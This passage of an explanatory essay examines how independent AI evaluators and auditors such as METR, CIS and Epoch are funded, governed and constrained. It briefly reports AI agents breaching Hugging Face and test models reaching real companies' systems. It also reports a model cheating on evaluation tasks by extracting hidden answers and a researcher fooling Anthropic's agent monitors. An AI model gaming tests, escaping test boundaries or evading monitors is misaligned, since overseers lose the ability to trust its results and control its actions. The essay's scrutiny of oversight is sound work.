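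Free goods and services can also hide dependence. If a body spends $10 million a year and also uses $3 million worth of free computing from an AI company, that company supplies about 23% of its resources without appearing among its cash donors. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, avoids this problem by pricing such gifts. Its *Financial Transparency* page lists OpenAI's gift of access to ChatGPT Pro and Codex at $120,000. MATS publishes its bylaws and conflict-of-interest policy on the same page.

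American charities, including METR and CIS, file a yearly tax return called Form 990, which anyone can read. It names the directors and breaks income down by type. The charity must also state whether anyone outside the board can elect directors and whether it has a written conflict-of-interest policy. The public copy normally leaves out donors' names, so the form is more useful for checking a charity's leaders than its funders.

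Corrections are often a good sign, because a body that has published hundreds of findings and never corrected one has probably not checked them carefully. OpenAI revised its published description of the Hugging Face breach, for example by adding that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes are a failure only if they are made silently.

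### The questions applied to METR and CIS

METR assesses a handful of AI companies and needs their cooperation, whereas CIS writes safeguards for thousands of organisations and can do most of that work without anyone's permission. In the table, "to check" marks points that a reader would have to look up in the body's bylaws or tax return.

| Question | METR | CIS |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Names its donors but not their shares; gets free model access of unstated value | Memberships, products and services; shares to check |
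| Leaders | Directors include a former METR executive and the head of another AI safety institute; who appoints them is to check | Who appoints and removes directors is to check |
| Blocking publication | OpenAI had to approve at least two reports; no company could veto the *Frontier Risk Report* | CIS decides when a Benchmark is ready; no stated answer for its pilot with OpenAI |
| Conflicts | Promises to disclose in each company assessment any conflict it cannot remove | Names the vendors that coauthor its AI guides; its announcement of the pilot does not discuss conflicts |
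| Errors | Dated versions of its reviews | Numbered versions; users propose changes by ticket |
| Repeating the work | Open-source test platform, but often secret models | Software can recheck each setting; the choice of 18 Controls rests on judgement |
| Copying and leaving | Anyone can read its reports and run its platform | Users may copy the Controls for non-commercial purposes but may not distribute altered versions |

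METR has tightened its rules on donations. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to donations from AI companies' employees, though it excluded senior decision-makers and kept such gifts below half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

METR does not accept funding from AI companies, but it does use what it calls "significant free tokens", the units in which companies charge for the use of their models. Unlike MATS, METR does not give a dollar value for them in its general account of its funding, so a reader cannot tell how expensive they would be to replace. Its donors also include the UK's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office, so it would have a conflict of interest in judging either body.

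Access probably gives developers more influence over METR than tokens do. One reader commented under METR's *Frontier Risk Report* that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." Of the 22 risk assessments listed in METR's *Featured Research*, METR labels 19 as partnerships with a company. The three without company involvement cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. If OpenAI stopped cooperating, METR could still test the models OpenAI sells, but it couldn't test OpenAI's internal models or read their full recorded reasoning.

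According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research charges market rates to test AI models but refuses payment that depends on the result, and staff with a financial interest in a company step aside. Fees let an evaluator grow without relying on donors, but a client that dislikes the findings can hire someone else next time. METR charges no fee, but a developer can still decline to invite it back.

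METR publishes enough about its methods for readers to see how much its results depend on its choices. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on the test tasks, for instance by extracting hidden answers. Counting the cheating as failure gave a horizon of about 11 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a range so wide that METR did not treat any of the three figures as robust. Publishing only the highest or lowest figure would have misled readers about how much METR knew.

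METR also keeps old versions of its work. When Anthropic revised a report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would sabotage the company's work, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February and March versions and explained the differences. METR had seen the unredacted report but readers had not, so they still had to trust its judgement about the redacted parts.

CIS's ordinary work is easier to check, because a company that doubts a Benchmark can read the recommended setting and test it. The weak point is the licence, which forbids anyone to publish an edited version of the CIS Controls without permission. If CIS started serving its sponsors instead of its users, volunteers would have to get that permission or write a new list.

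### CIS's pilot with OpenAI

On 3 September 2026 the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot that applies AI to ordinary security: state and local bodies will use OpenAI's technology to find and fix weaknesses in their networks. The first group includes water systems, and participants get training and hands-on help, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services*. The pilot will then produce guidance for other public bodies.

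A town with one IT worker may get more from a free tool and a few days of help than from another list of security controls. CIS's technology chief, Brian Calkin, told Cybersecurity Dive that AI has lowered the skill attackers need, and that local governments are among the most targeted organisations and have the fewest resources. Many local governments also left CIS's MS-ISAC when it lost its federal funding and began to charge.

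The pilot is part of a $1 billion commitment that OpenAI set out in OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Little of this may be cash. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that it will come as subsidised access to models, training, technical support and partnerships. Several answers are missing from CIS's announcement:

- whether CIS itself receives money or credits, and how much they are worth
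- whether OpenAI may approve or block the findings
- who may see and keep the data on participants' weaknesses
- whether the pilot will compare OpenAI's models with a competitor's, or with no AI at all

OpenAI also sells to the governments that CIS advises. A week after the pilot began, OpenAI announced in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) that it would waive its licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, and halve its usage prices for federal, state, local and tribal governments. A town with 200 users would save $36,000 a year in licence fees but would still pay for usage. The pilot's recommendations will therefore go to potential OpenAI customers under the name of CIS, a non-profit they trust.

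The lack of a comparison group could matter most. If 20 towns get the models and hands-on help and then fix flaws twice as fast, most of the improvement may come from the help. CIS could test this by giving another 20 towns the same help without the models. It could also publish its agreement with OpenAI and promise to report on the towns that gained nothing. CIS's reputation is valuable to OpenAI, so CIS should be able to negotiate these terms.

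### OpenAI's money and FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research non-profit, launched FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems for evaluating AI models, in November 2024. Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. OpenAI also had most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them did not know that OpenAI was paying.

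Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied in January 2025 that Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath until around the launch of o3. He called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems. OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3.

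Epoch was also preparing about 50 problems that it would keep from OpenAI. A hidden set of this size can expose serious cheating. A model with a true success rate of 25% would solve five or fewer of the 50 problems less than 1% of the time, so a score of five would be a strong reason for suspicion. The same model would solve ten or fewer about 26% of the time by chance, so a score of ten would be weak evidence of cheating.

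In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, and it scored about 10%. Only a tester other than OpenAI could have found the gap between this score and the one from December. The gap does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the December one and may have had less computing time for each problem.

Epoch has since become more open about money than many of its peers. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists the date and amount of every donation of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Readers can use the list to judge how much Epoch depends on one donor. A list of donations may not include payments for commissioned work, such as OpenAI's payment for FrontierMath, so readers should also look for contracts.

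### Irregular and the risk of a shared tester

Irregular, a private company, tests the security of AI models for their developers. In 2026, models that Meta and Google were testing reached the systems of real companies, and both tests involved Irregular, according to reports by CNN in August and The Indian Express in September. Dubach notes that OpenAI later said incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute were separate from the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

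The overlap does not show that Irregular caused either incident. If Irregular set up both test networks, the fault may lie in a method it uses for every client. If each developer configured its own network, the shared tester may be a coincidence, and the developers have to fix the problem. Each of the three companies would need to say who set the boundary of the test, who was watching the model, and who could have stopped it.

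A shared tester can also make accidents rarer but more widespread. Suppose five developers each use a different tester, and each tester independently has a 10% chance per year of leaving a test network open by mistake. The chance that at least one developer has an accident in a given year is about 41%, and the chance that all five do is one in 100,000. If all five use the same tester and the same setup, the chance of any accident falls to 10%, but an accident affects all five.

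A good shared tester may still be the safer choice, because it can learn from one client's accident and correct its method for its other clients. It can warn the others only if its contracts allow it, so developers that share a tester should agree in advance that it may describe an accident to all of them without naming the client.

### What evaluators may not publish

An evaluator needs confidential information, and the agreement that protects that information can also give the company power over the results. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* described METR's early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and said METR did not yet have formal arrangements for access. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, and that none of its other published reports had this condition. Its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6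 Sol had the same condition.

METR defends these reviews because it thinks developers should be able to share technical details without making them public. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions as a result of the review. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The findings were also mostly mild, which made the informal understanding easier to keep.

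METR had better terms for a larger report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. The report assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies supplied their most capable internal models and could decide which of their secrets METR published, but they could not veto the report.

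However, each company had the right to withdraw silently until it approved the release of its information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company joined and then left. METR could solve this by announcing how many companies start each assessment. It would not have to name those that leave, although with so few developers, people would probably guess which ones they were.

METR also decided for itself which redactions were important enough to mention. It admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions, and that it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions. This unusual candor gives readers a reason to trust what METR published, but they still can't judge what it left out.

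METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy and codenames for unreleased models. When staff comment on a developer, they may use only public information. If a researcher knows from confidential work that a company's public claim is false, this rule may prevent them from correcting it. Companies would be unlikely to share secrets with METR without some such rule, so an agreement between a developer and an evaluator should state in advance which findings the evaluator may always publish.

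### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to the company using embedded evaluators. These are outside experts who work inside a developer instead of testing a finished model from their own offices. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI.

An earlier project suggests what they could find. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors its AI agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes. METR concluded that such an attack would be very hard for current models. Testing a finished model from outside could not have revealed this.

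An embedded evaluator also works alongside the people they evaluate and depends on the company for access to its offices and systems. Both commitments are voluntary, so the companies can end them. Before giving these commitments much weight, an outsider would want to know who chooses and pays the evaluators, what they may publish, and whether the company must announce that it has removed one.

The White House accord of 29 September goes further in that it covers six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It could still be useful if the companies publish their auditors' names and findings, since breaking a public promise at least embarrasses a company somewhat.

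### State laws on auditors

State legislators have tried to give audits legal force. California's SB 813, as introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. A certified developer would have had a defence against some claims for injury or damage. This would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier, as bond issuers did with credit rating agencies. The bill tried to limit this by letting the attorney general withdraw a certifier's approval.

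California's AB 1405, in the version that passed the Assembly in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish a register and take reports of misconduct. This would give dissatisfied clients and employees somewhere to complain, though enrolment would not prove that an auditor is competent. Neither bill became law in 2025.

Yearly audits under Illinois's SB 315 start in 2028. An annual audit is better for checking whether a company follows procedures, such as investigating alarms, than for checking a model that may change every month. Legislators also have to decide what an auditor does with a bad finding. If only the company sees the report, the public learns little more than that an audit took place.

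### Who checks the auditors

Financial auditing already had rules, licences and large firms when Enron collapsed in 2001. The year before, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing the company and $27 million from other work for it. Congress then restricted what else auditors may sell to the companies they audit and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. The lead partner on an audit must also hand over to someone else after five years.

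An AI inspector could similarly pick a few audits each year, read the auditor's files, repeat some of the tests and publish the faults it found. It would need access to the same secrets as the auditor, so a government agency or a body with legal powers could do the job more easily than a charity. The inspector would need oversight too, which courts and legislators already provide for other agencies.

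Finding independent people may be harder than writing the rules. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI and with DeepMind's chief scientist before she founded METR, according to METR's *Beth Barnes*. METR board member Adam Gleave used to work at Google DeepMind and now runs FAR.AI, an AI safety institute, according to *Adam Gleave*. Another board member helped set up METR and is now on leave from it, according to METR's *Emma Abele*. Ryan Greenblatt took part in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach as Redwood Research's chief scientist, and METR now lists him among its technical staff.

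These connections are not evidence of bias. People who have trained frontier models know where to look for problems, and Barnes explains that METR has to compete with AI companies for the same researchers. But friends and former colleagues may share assumptions as well as loyalties, so agreement between two reports is weaker confirmation when the people who wrote them trained together.

Banning everyone who has recently worked for a developer would rule out many qualified auditors. Suppose 200 people are qualified to audit frontier models, and 120 of them have worked for one of four developers in the past two years, 30 at each. A general ban would leave only 80 people eligible to audit any of the four. If auditors were barred only from auditing their own former employer, 170 would be eligible for each developer. The narrower rule seems better while the pool is small, provided that auditors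 also disclose shares, job offers and close personal ties.

Auditors can also bring in people from outside the field. A bank examiner or an air-accident investigator may not know how to train a model, but can tell whether a company kept its logs, followed up on an alarm or pressed a witness to change their account. Some of the most serious failures in the Hugging Face case were of this kind.
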